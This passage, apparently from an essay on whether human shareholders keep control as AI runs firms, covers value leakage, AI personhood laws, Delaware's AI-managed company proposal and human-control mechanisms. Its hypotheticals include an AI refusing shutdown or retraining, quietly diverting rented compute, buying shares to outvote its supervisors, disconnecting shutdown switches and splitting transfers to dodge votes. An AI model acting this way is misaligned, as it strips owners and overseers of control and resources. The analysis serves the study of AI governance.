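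Other companies face less pressure. Technology and communications companies had a shareholder yield (the cash they return to shareholders relative to their market value) of 0.28% in July, compared with 1.99% for the rest of the US market (李, 2026, *微软等五大科技巨头因AI开支大砍八成回购 股东回报比例创至少15年新低*). Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported in June that total US buybacks had reached a record in dollar terms, with banks and energy companies buying back more while the largest AI spenders cut back.

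A year of heavy building can't show whether payouts will stay low. Managers may expect data centres to earn more than shareholders could earn elsewhere, in which case shareholders should want them to keep the cash. The situation would look more like Critch's scenario if payouts stayed low after the data centres were finished and profitable, and shareholders who asked for the money couldn't get it.

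### When returns or force matter more than saving

Small differences in returns can outweigh differences in saving. If everyone earns 10%, an owner who reinvests 95% of her returns grows her wealth by 9.5% a year, while one who reinvests 99% grows it by 9.9%. The first owner would match that growth if she earned 10.42%. A fund fee of half a percentage point, or an AI manager that kept that much for itself, would therefore slow her growth more than her extra spending does.

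This suggests a stronger version of Critch's argument, in which companies that ignore people win by earning more rather than by saving more. Critch expected that anyone who wanted to keep up would copy these companies or invest in them. Christiano asked why such companies would be better at gaining influence, since people who care about human flourishing can also invest for the future. If Critch is right, shareholders could still keep their share of the wealth by buying into these companies, but their investment would help cause their loss of control.

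Governments can offset differences in saving with fairly small transfers. At a 10% return, Christiano's owner falls behind by 0.4% of her wealth a year, so a yearly transfer of that size would let her keep pace. He pointed out that taxes typically move far more than this from heavy savers to light ones. Countries with low taxes might attract capital and grow faster, but he expected that effect to be even slower.

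Reinvesting everything matters most when owners compete for a prize they can't share. Suppose two ferry companies bid for the only terminal in a port, and one has $100 million while the other has $99 million because it paid a dividend. In ordinary growth, the second company would end up 1% smaller, but here it may lose the whole port. Executives have a similar reason to pay out nothing if they think the first company to build a much more capable AI will take the entire market. A race to claim resources in space would create the same pressure if whoever arrived first could keep them.

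Armed conflict could have the same effect. Christiano thought competition was most likely to do harm through insecure property rights or a war between blocs that save at different rates. A bloc that consumed less could build a stronger army and win long before compound growth had made it much richer. If an owner on the losing side lost half of her property, her share would shrink as much as if she had saved 95% instead of 99% while the economy grew 28-million-fold.

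## Whether the returns go to owners or to AI systems

Value leakage refers to returns on human-owned capital that end up under the control of AI systems or other agents. It can cause an owner to fall behind even if she reinvests every dollar she receives. Executives and fund managers have always taken a cut of returns, and in an AI-run economy the AI systems might take one too. Beren Millidge, the AI researcher who compares shareholders with landed aristocrats, thinks such cuts could eventually leave most wealth outside human control.

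### What the law allows

An AI system can't own anything today. US law treats it as a thing, so any money it earns belongs to a person or a company. Judges might decide otherwise, because American courts can make law as well as apply it. Some states have tried to rule this out. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), 12 states have had bills to do so since 2022, and Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs.

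The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to recognise the legal personhood of AI, plants, bodies of water, astronomical objects or weather. A Tennessee law from April 2026 excludes AI, software and all machines from the state code's definition of "person" (FastDemocracy, *HB 849*). Oklahoma's House passed a bill on AI personhood by 94 votes to 2 in March (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026), but it had not become law by September. That month, a Kentucky legislator announced a bill that would deny AI personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

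Recent bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would expressly bar AI systems from owning property, AI Frontiers reports. Missouri's bill would stop them from holding title to land, intellectual property or digital assets, and from serving as a company's officer, director or manager (Didonna 2026, *Bills would prohibit AI from being spouses, therapists and managers*). The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has similar bans and would give ownership of anything an AI system generates to the person responsible for the system's "development, deployment, or operation".

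If a ferry company's AI invents a more efficient propeller, both the developer that built the system and the company that uses it could claim the invention under Ohio's wording. Their contract, which the developer may well have written, would probably decide who gets it. So even a strict ban on AI systems owning property wouldn't guarantee that the returns went to the shareholders of the firm using the AI.

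### Control without ownership

The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that US law may already allow software to control a company that owns property. Someone would set up a limited liability company, a flexible kind of business whose owners are called members. She would sign an operating agreement that commits the company to doing whatever a particular AI system decides, give the company some money, and then resign as its only member. The company would keep the money and have no human owner.

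State laws often dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, such as 90 days. Bayern thinks a carefully written agreement could sometimes avoid this, but other lawyers disagree. Two companies might also try being each other's only member, like the two firms that bought all of each other's shares. A judge might refuse to recognise either arrangement, but only if somebody noticed it and brought a case.

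Delaware's secretary of state, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, has been more doubtful. She told a state commission that an AI agent could raise money or buy companies but probably couldn't start a limited liability company, because the state's rules involve various "human touches" (Government Technology). She now wants to test a new kind of company managed by an AI agent, which Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. The company could buy and sell property, take on debts and go to court at the agent's direction. Its single member would have to keep enough capital in it, and would be liable for its debts only if the member failed to do that or used the company for fraud or a deliberate violation of the law.

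The June draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), has other safeguards. A committee with ten voting members would approve each company, the applicant would have to be able to shut down the agent, and the programme would end after 30 months. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that one of the plan's two promoters would run the programme and the other heads a firm that is building it. The chairman of the House Oversight Committee demanded documents about the plan in October, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn (2026) reported in November, in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, that nobody had introduced the bill.

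The member of such a company would be in much the same position as a small shareholder in a public company today. She could also limit her losses. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by the economist Claudio Zucca, who warns that owners can create AI-run entities at almost no cost and split their business among them. Suppose an owner divides $10 million equally among 100 entities. If one of them causes $5 million of damage, the victims can collect only the $100,000 it holds, and the owner keeps the profits of the other 99.

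The new state bans mostly leave these routes open. AI Frontiers notes that the bans don't settle whether a corporation can have managers who aren't people. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026, so the idea isn't confined to Delaware (Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*).

AI agents already spend money that belongs to others. Luna, the AI agent that manages Andon Labs' shop in San Francisco, started with $100,000, and thousands of agents have traded crypto tokens for their users. A bank account is tied to a customer the bank has identified, but whoever has the private key to a crypto wallet, a long secret number, controls the coins in it. An AI system can hold that key, and although the coins would still legally belong to someone else, their owner might not be able to get them back without the AI's cooperation.

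### Why an AI worker would earn so little

An AI system can become rich only if it earns more than it costs to run. Suppose a ferry company pays a human timetable planner $80,000 a year, and an AI system can do the same work for $2,000 of computing. If only one developer sells such a system, that developer can charge nearly $80,000. If five developers sell equally good ones, they can undercut one another to win customers until the price is close to $2,000. The AI system can't bargain for higher pay, because the company can run another copy.

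The ferry company has now saved about $78,000, but it may not keep the money. If rival ferry companies have made the same saving, competition will push fares down until passengers receive most of it. But if competitors all need something they can't copy, the saving goes to whoever owns it. If they need the port's only terminal, for example, its owner can raise the rent. If there aren't enough chips for everybody who wants an AI planner, companies will bid up the price of computing, and the chip owners will receive the saving.

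The evidence from 2026 fits this, although the examples are few and the market is young. Brian Kelly's AI agents cost him less than 1% of what his previous hedge fund did, and so far he has kept the savings. On many days at the Stockholm café, the bill for running the AI equals or exceeds sales, so all of that day's revenue goes to the AI's suppliers. The largest technology companies pass much of the money flowing into AI on to sellers of chips, buildings and power through their spending on data centres, and Anthropic does the same through its huge commitments to computing suppliers.

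An investor who owned only ferry companies might automate all of them and gain nothing. One who owned a small share of every asset would receive the surplus wherever it went, except for the part that reached customers as lower prices. Which assets are scarce also changes over time, since manufacturers can build more chip factories but not more coastline. Swedish landowners did well out of industrialisation for a similar reason.

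An AI system could earn more than its running costs if it had something other copies lacked, such as years of dealings with a particular supplier. Copies could also refuse to undercut one another. The price agreement in the vending machine simulation soon broke down, which suggests such agreements may not last. But copies with the same aims might have less reason to cheat.

### How value could leak

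Millidge thinks AI systems will keep part of the surplus because owners won't know how much there is. Suppose an owner has three identical data centres to rent to three AI agents, which could earn $10 million, $7 million and $4 million from using one. If she knew these figures, she could charge each agent almost all of what it could earn and collect nearly $21 million. If she has to set one price for all three, her best price is $7 million, which two agents will pay, for a total of $14 million. One data centre stays empty, and the most productive agent keeps $3 million. Millidge expects owners to know least about what agents can earn in new industries, where growth is also fastest.

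Copying would narrow the gap. If anyone could run the best agent, copies of it would compete for the data centres and push the rent towards $10 million. Owners therefore lose value mainly to agents whose advantage is hard to copy or hard to see.

Even small leaks could matter if AI systems reinvested them. Suppose people start out owning everything, capital returns 20% a year, AI systems keep one-twentieth of the return, and both sides reinvest all they have. After a year, $100 of capital has become $119 for the owners and $1 for the AI systems. If r is the return and λ is the fraction of it that leaks, then

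human share after t years = ((1 + (1 − λ)r) ÷ (1 + r))ᵗ

At these rates, the human share halves in about 83 years. If capital returns 100% a year, it halves in about 27.

| Part of the return that leaks | Years until the human share halves, at a 20% return | At a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 416 | 138 |
| 5% | 83 | 27 |
| 20% | 20 | 6.6 |
| 50% | 8 | 2.4 |

The owners' wealth would still grow nearly 1.9 million-fold over 83 years at a 20% return. But they would lose influence relative to the AI systems, which matters a great deal if wealth buys political power or armies and much less if the owners only want to live well.

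Millidge guesses that established owners captured less than half of the new value during the Industrial Revolution and capture less than half today, which would put them in the bottom row. But the rest went to other people who could legally own it. During the Industrial Revolution these were industrialists and workers, and today they are mostly founders and employees. For the bottom row to apply to humanity, AI systems would have to be both able and willing to keep what they gained.

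The table also assumes that nothing flows back. AI systems with money of their own would buy chips and energy from human-owned companies, and governments could tax them. If a fraction μ of the AI systems' returns reaches people, the human share stops falling at

long-run human share = μ ÷ (λ + μ)

With 5% of human wealth leaking to AI systems and 20% of AI wealth flowing back, people would keep 80% of all wealth indefinitely. A modest tax could therefore offset a lot of leakage, if tax collectors could find the money.

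The best reason to doubt Millidge's forecast is that an AI system with intent alignment would hand over whatever surplus it discovered, so the owner wouldn't need to know how much to ask for. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, gives an example in which even a loyal system ends up on its own. The system serves a billionaire, and after he dies it carries on doing what it thinks he would have wanted. It might refuse to let anyone shut it down or retrain it, since that would interfere with his wishes. Ordinarily his heirs would inherit both the fortune and the AI, but they would have trouble collecting if he had put the money in a company like Bayern's.

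A disloyal system wouldn't need an account of its own to divert returns, either. The ferry company's AI could rent twice as much computing as it needs and use half of it for its own projects. The company's books would show only a large computing bill. This would be a perquisite in Jensen and Meckling's sense, like the chief executive's half-empty flagship, and a law against AI ownership wouldn't prevent it.

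### The East India Company's servants

The English East India Company, founded in 1600, faced the same difficulty with its human employees, who worked in Asia while its directors sat in London. A letter and its reply could take more than a year, so the directors had little idea what a capable man in Madras or Calcutta could earn. They paid junior clerks as little as £5 a year and let them trade for themselves between Asian ports, while the company kept the main trade with Europe.

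Some East India Company employees became much richer than their salaries could have made them. Thomas Pitt, a governor of Madras, bought a diamond for about £20,000 and sold it for over £100,000. After the battle of Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive, who commanded the company's army in Bengal, accepted about £234,000 from the ruler he had helped put on the throne. The company gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765, yet by 1772 it couldn't pay its debts. Its employees' private enrichment was only one cause, along with war, famine and a financial crisis. The government lent the company about £1.4 million and limited its dividend.

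Money that went to the East India Company's employees instead of its shareholders also bought control of the company. In the 1760s Clive bought company stock and divided it among his friends to gain votes against directors who threatened his income from Bengal. An AI system with enough money of its own could likewise gain votes in the firm that was supposed to supervise it by buying shares, unless the law stopped it from voting them.

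In other respects the history is less favourable to Millidge. Servants had to go home eventually, many spent their fortunes on country houses, and their heirs divided what was left, so nobody compounded a 5% leak for 83 years. From the 1780s the governor-general Charles Cornwallis raised officials' salaries and stopped them from trading, which shows that owners with a government behind them can reduce leakage after it has become serious. When Parliament ended the company's trading in 1833, it guaranteed the shareholders a dividend of 10.5% a year, so they collected dividends for four more decades from a company they barely controlled.

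Private trade may even have made the shareholders richer. The sociologist Emily Erikson argues that servants looking for their own profits found new ports and goods that the company could then use. The directors' threat to dismiss dishonest servants also worked partly because a dismissed servant would lose his private trade. The Dutch East India Company forbade most private trade, and its servants smuggled instead.

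AI systems would not retire and could reinvest for as long as someone kept them running, so the compounding in the table is more realistic for them than it was for Clive. On the other hand, owners might be able to search an AI system's mind or replace it with an honest copy, which the East India Company's directors could never do with their servants.

### Should AI systems own property?

Salib and Goldstein propose openly giving AI systems property, which would resemble the servants' privileges. They consider an AI system that has its own aims and that people can shut down or retrain whenever they like. Such a system has little to lose by fighting people, and people who understand this have a reason to strike first. They argue that if the system could make contracts, own what it earned and sue anyone who took it, both sides would gain from continued trade and would lose those gains by attacking.

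Suppose the AI system would win everything, worth $100 million to it, with probability p, and would get nothing if it lost. If peace is worth V to it, attacking pays when

p × $100 million > V

If V, the amount the system expects to earn and keep in peace, is zero, any chance of winning is enough to make fighting worthwhile. If V is $40 million, the system needs a better than 40% chance. The rights help most while AI systems are useful but not yet strong enough to be confident of winning. As their chances improve, V has to grow to keep the peace, so people would have to leave them more and more. Assadi objects that the argument relies on AI systems wanting human labour, and V does shrink if people have nothing left to sell. Owners of land or power stations would still have something to offer, but the AI systems might prefer to take it by force instead of trading for it.

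If AI systems owned property, courts could also punish them by taking it away. AI Frontiers points out that an AI agent needs money and computing power to pursue its goals, so the threat of losing them might lead it to obey the law whether or not it is conscious. Zucca's objection applies here too. An AI system that could copy itself could leave each risky deal to a copy with hardly any money, so a fine would cost the other copies nothing. To prevent this, courts would have to treat the copies as one owner, which would be hard if the copies ran in different countries.

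Barnett accepts that people would end up with a smaller share of wealth and power, and he doesn't think this is necessarily bad. He distinguishes a peaceful decline, in which people live well beside more powerful AI systems, from a violent one. He argues that parents let their children grow up and compete with them, and he sees no moral reason to deny the same freedom to an AI system with a sufficiently sophisticated mind. He would extend rights gradually, because people have little experience of how such systems behave. A critic of this outlook asked whether it amounted to surrendering in advance to whoever takes over, and if so, whether someone who holds it would also give the critic all their possessions.

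The critic's joke points to a gap in the moral case for shareholders. A person can think an AI system deserves a fair chance without thinking she should give it her pension. Under Barnett's argument, AI systems could earn and keep new wealth without anybody giving up what they already own. But if AI systems earn most of the new wealth, existing owners' influence still shrinks.

Copying makes this worse, because a developer could create a million AI systems overnight, each with a right to earn and save. A government that promised each one a basic income could go bankrupt, and giving each one a vote could let the developer decide an election. Narrower rights would avoid these problems. AI Frontiers suggests specific bans, such as on AI systems voting or holding bank accounts or shares, instead of ruling out every kind of legal status.

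Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, expect narrow rights for AI to keep widening. They argue that almost any such right could lead gradually to human disempowerment, and that an AI agent running a company entirely by itself would already have a corporation's rights in practice. They want every AI system to be registered and controlled by a human, with its decisions readable in court. They warn most strongly about rights that let holdings compound, such as the right to own shares, because an AI system can build small holdings into large ones without any further change in the law.

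Shareholders might still choose to share their profits with AI systems. Suppose letting an AI system keep 5% of what it earns makes it work better, raising the annual return from 20% to 22%. The owners then receive 20.9%, so they gain from the start. If every owner makes the same bargain and everyone reinvests everything, the human share of wealth halves in about 77 years. No single owner could prevent this by refusing the bargain, and the wealth of an owner who refused would grow more slowly than that of the others.

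## Arrangements meant to keep human ownership effective

No single owner can stop value from passing to AI systems or outvote a founder who holds a majority of the votes, so most proposals for protecting owners would change the rules for everyone. Some would spread capital more widely. Others would bar a company's managers, human or AI, from taking certain actions without the owners' consent.

### From gifts to shutdown devices

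Trammell and Ho's full ranking, from June 2026, runs from gifts, which give people no control over capital, to machines that people can switch off.

| Arrangement | Who holds the capital | What people can do if a firm ignores them |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Wealthy donors | Appeal to the donors |
| Universal basic income | Private owners | Elect politicians who will tax or regulate the firm |
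| Sovereign wealth fund | The state | Elect politicians who will use the fund's votes |
| Universal basic capital | Each citizen | Vote or sell their own shares |
| Universal basic capital with shutdown devices | Each citizen | Switch off machines they own |

The shutdown devices would work like a strike. Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy and welfare states may have flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because employers needed skilled workers and because literate workers living close together in cities could organise. If a government refused them political representation, they could stop work. Once robots do all the work, people can no longer threaten to strike, but citizens who owned the robots could switch them off.

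Suppose the ferry company rents its 1,000 robots from 1,000 citizens, each of whom can switch off her own. If 300 citizens switch theirs off together, the company loses 30% of its labour until it makes a deal. A citizen who acts alone loses her rent and barely disrupts the ferries, so the owners would have to organise, as strikers do.

The switches don't require the company's AI to obey anybody, so they could work even if votes failed. But the AI would probably maintain the robots and could disconnect the switches unnoticed unless somebody tested them. The company could also buy robots without switches. If these expanded its fleet by 20% a year, the citizens' robots would make up 40% of the fleet after five years and 16% after ten. A law could require a switch in every new machine, but lenders and insurers would probably charge the company more than a foreign rival without switches.

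Trammell and Ho admit that building destructive devices into critical infrastructure might sound "cartoonish" and would carry immense risks if done badly. For example, a hacker who stole enough codes could black out a city, and a few owners of power stations could demand a ransom. They call such a change to the capital stock "unprecedented" and use it mainly to show how far control could go. They also think the fears behind it may be too fatalistic, because rich countries already support many people who don't work.

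Trammell and Ho discuss why a government should give people capital instead of a basic income they could use to buy shares themselves. One reason is that people may save too little because they are used to living on wages. Another is that concentrated ownership could endanger everyone else if, for instance, the richest owners could build armies of self-replicating drones. A state may also be able to arrange some kinds of control more cheaply than millions of small owners could buy them separately.

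### Who is offering shares

Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, paid in stock. A public fund would hold the stock, and the government would get votes and board seats. According to *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (Diamandis, 2026), Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and would at first pay each American a little over $1,000 a year.

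Paying $1,000 to about 340 million people would cost roughly 5% of the fund each year, a far higher percentage than technology companies now return to shareholders. The fund would therefore have to either use its votes to demand larger payouts or sell shares and lose votes. The fund would protect the public against founders who ignored them, but it would also bring government officials closer to the position of the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*.

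*OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman suggested a much smaller transfer, in which leading AI companies would give 5% of their equity to US sovereign funds. OpenAI had proposed a public wealth fund in April. Futurism objected that the fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts, but under the proposal it could also invest in the wider economy.

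Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a fund for public purposes, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If those rises compound, a tenfold increase in value would allow five additions, which could bring the fund's holding to 15%. But Anthropic owns the fund, so the people the fund helps would get no say in the company.

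In November 2026, SpaceX and Elon Musk each pledged one SpaceX share for every child with an active Trump Account, an investment account the US government created for children. Berkowitz (2026), in *Musk makes $18 billion SpaceX stock pledge for every kid in America*, reports that this doubled an offer Musk had made in October. According to Lin (2026), in *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, SpaceX will issue new shares for its half, which dilutes existing investors, and Musk's half has to wait until June 2027. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, proposes accounts that would give adults a stake in technology shares too.

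Sinkewicz (2026) notes in *Elon Musk, SpaceX pledge major stock donations to active Trump Accounts* that the company's gift consists of ordinary Class A shares. If all 72 million American children received two shares each, they would own 144 million, about 3% as many as Musk. They would therefore have a claim on profits but almost no say in how the company is run. Diamandis reports that the accounts' rules prevent children from selling donated stock for five years or until the end of the year they turn 17, whichever comes first. This ban has one advantage for human ownership, because AI-run firms can't buy the children's shares during that time.

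### Open Global Investment

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes letting people all over the world buy shares in the companies that develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do roughly whatever a person can. In his most detailed example, a single listed American company leads the field. Individuals, charities, pension funds and foreign governments buy its shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. The board meets more often than usual and has its own means of checking on the company. The US government regulates the company and can block a product or halt development, but promises not to seize it or impose special punitive taxes on it. Bostrom also describes a version with several companies, which is closer to the present situation.

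The plan relies on property law because investors already trust that law. Politicians and business leaders who own shares have a personal reason to oppose confiscation, and rival countries can invest in the leading company as well as compete with it. The US Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes private property, whereas Congress can override a treaty with a later law. In 1946 Congress cut Britain off from nuclear technology that Britain and the US had developed together, despite a wartime promise to keep cooperating.

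Bostrom argues that wide share ownership would also be fairer than nationalisation. He estimates that the Gini coefficient for share ownership worldwide is 0.90 to 0.92. If the United States nationalised AI and every American had an equal stake, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because the other 95.8% of the world would have nothing. These figures measure share ownership, but votes could be far more concentrated. Bostrom gives an example with three classes of share, which carry 1, 10 and 1,000 votes each. If everyone else held one-vote shares, someone with the 1,000-vote shares could control the company by owning about 0.1% of it. He says these numbers are only illustrative and that votes should ideally be spread widely too.

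He also suggests giving countries a shutdown device to deter the United States from seizing the company. For example, nine countries could each hold a key, and the data centres could run only while at least four kept sending signed messages, so six countries would have to stay silent to stop them. Large groups of shareholders could hold keys in the same way, so that one angry owner or one stolen key couldn't halt a company.

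Anthropic's flotation in November 2026 adopted half of this model, letting far more people share in the profits but giving them little control. Zinner reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the flotation and a private sale alongside it. According to Lichtenberg, it created five classes of common stock and offered only one to the public. The founders kept their majority, and seven companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, bought $26 billion of shares with no general vote.

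In an online discussion of Bostrom's proposal, one reader objected that directors have a legal duty to shareholders while everybody bears the risk, so competition would push directors to put speed before safety. The proposal allows for a public benefit corporation like Anthropic, but that doesn't remove the competition. Bostrom replied that a dangerous project would need approval from both the company and the government, whereas a nationalised project would need only the government's. Shareholders could influence the company's decision only if their votes could change the board.

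The same reader worried that the plan would entrench existing investors. Bostrom means it to last only until superintelligence arrives, but by then the company might be powerful enough to block any reform that hurt its owners. Another participant objected to rewarding founders and early investors for increasing the risk of human extinction. This person had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion. It was reportedly worth at least 1,500 times that when it filed to go public. The investment would have carried no vote, because the manager of a pooled investment vehicle would have held it.

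Bostrom answered that early investors had bought their stakes under the existing rules and governments should not confiscate their gains afterwards. He would accept higher taxes on enormous fortunes, such as an extra 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, but not rates close to 100%. This protects cash-flow rights, but leaves early investors' voting power largely intact.

Another objection was that a company's insiders could train a superintelligence to favour them over other shareholders. Bostrom replied that government officials and charity executives also misuse their positions. That is a reasonable defence of companies compared with governments and charities, but it gives outside shareholders no way to stop the insiders.

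### Decisions reserved for human votes

Shareholders could delegate most decisions to an AI and keep a few for themselves. The ferry company's charter might require a shareholder vote before anyone changes whose orders the AI obeys, moves major assets to another business or cancels the dividend. The second requirement would guard against leakage and the third against endless reinvestment. All three would work better if the software enforced them, for example by rejecting new instructions without a digital signature that shareholders release after a vote.

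A founder with most of the votes could still win every ballot. Trammell and Ho mention that share structures could let minority shareholders veto certain changes. If changes at the ferry company also needed a majority of the shares its founder doesn't own, holders of 45% of the company could block them, even though she would keep her 10% stake and her control of the board. Tesla counted other shareholders' votes separately in its 2024 vote on Musk's pay.

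The cost of reserving decisions for a shareholder vote depends mainly on how many are reserved. If each vote delays a $1 billion ferry company by a month and costs it $500,000, four votes a year cost $2 million, or 0.2% of the company's value. Four hundred would cost a fifth of its value, and a rival that left everything to its AI would soon pull ahead. A short list is affordable, but an AI might avoid a vote by splitting one large transfer into 50 that are each too small to require one. The charter could count related transfers together, but someone would have to notice that they were related.

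Delaware law already gives shareholders a vote on certain major transactions, and Anthropic's employees vote on a few protected matters. Delaware law does not give shareholders a vote on changes to an AI's instructions, so a company would have to add that right to its charter.

### Required pauses for board review

Directors also need time to understand what the AI is doing. The ferry company could keep its ships sailing but hold every upgrade to its AI for two weeks while the board decides whether to approve it. This would address legibility, provided the directors had someone competent to examine the upgrade.

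How far the pause sets the ferry company back depends on whether work continues during the review. Suppose a rival upgrades its AI every week, and each upgrade raises productivity by 1%. If the ferry company keeps developing new upgrades while the board reviews earlier ones, it stays two upgrades behind and is about 2% less productive. If it has to wait for approval before starting the next upgrade, it completes only 17 in a year to its rival's 52, and ends the year about 29% less productive than the rival. If it works ahead, however, it may have to discard later upgrades when the board rejects one they depend on.

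A government could remove the disadvantage against domestic competitors by requiring the same pause of every company. Bostrom's version with one leading company would also make pausing easier, because the government would hold back that company's competitors, but it would give the company much more power. He expects very rapid progress to leave many decisions to executives' judgement, much as war leaves them to commanders. Boards might most need long pauses in such a period, but the speed of progress would also make them hardest to maintain.

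OpenAI and Anthropic have adopted weaker checks. OpenAI's releases go ahead unless its foundation's safety committee intervenes. Anthropic's old charter required notice, but not for every upgrade.

### AI advisers who answer to owners

Owners could use their own AI advisers to decide when to vote, sell shares or object to a contract. Unlike the board's AI auditor, these advisers would take instructions only from the owners. They could warn an owner that a proposed share issue would reduce her share of the votes, or that the ferry company was paying far too much for computing. They could help with every weakness that makes ownership ineffective, but only where the owner still had a right she could use.

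If a million savers shared a good adviser that cost $10 million a year, each would pay $10 a year. Trammell and Ho similarly suggest that a sovereign wealth fund could be an inexpensive way for citizens to use their votes together. However, if one adviser served everybody, whoever trained it could influence every vote. Several advisers from different developers would cost more but would be harder for any one party to control.

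Giving the advisers access is the larger drawback for the company, because a rival that admits none keeps its secrets safer. The ferry company could let an adviser examine its records on the company's own computers and release only the answers to agreed questions, such as whether the AI has moved assets to a business the company doesn't own. Owners would then need proof that the company hadn't tampered with the adviser.

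Some investors, such as the hedge fund founder Brian Kelly, already use AI agents. But JPMorgan's Proxy IQ works for the fund manager rather than for savers, and Vanguard's voting-choice programme doesn't give savers an adviser. An owner's agent also can't check whose orders a company's AI follows unless the company lets it see the records.
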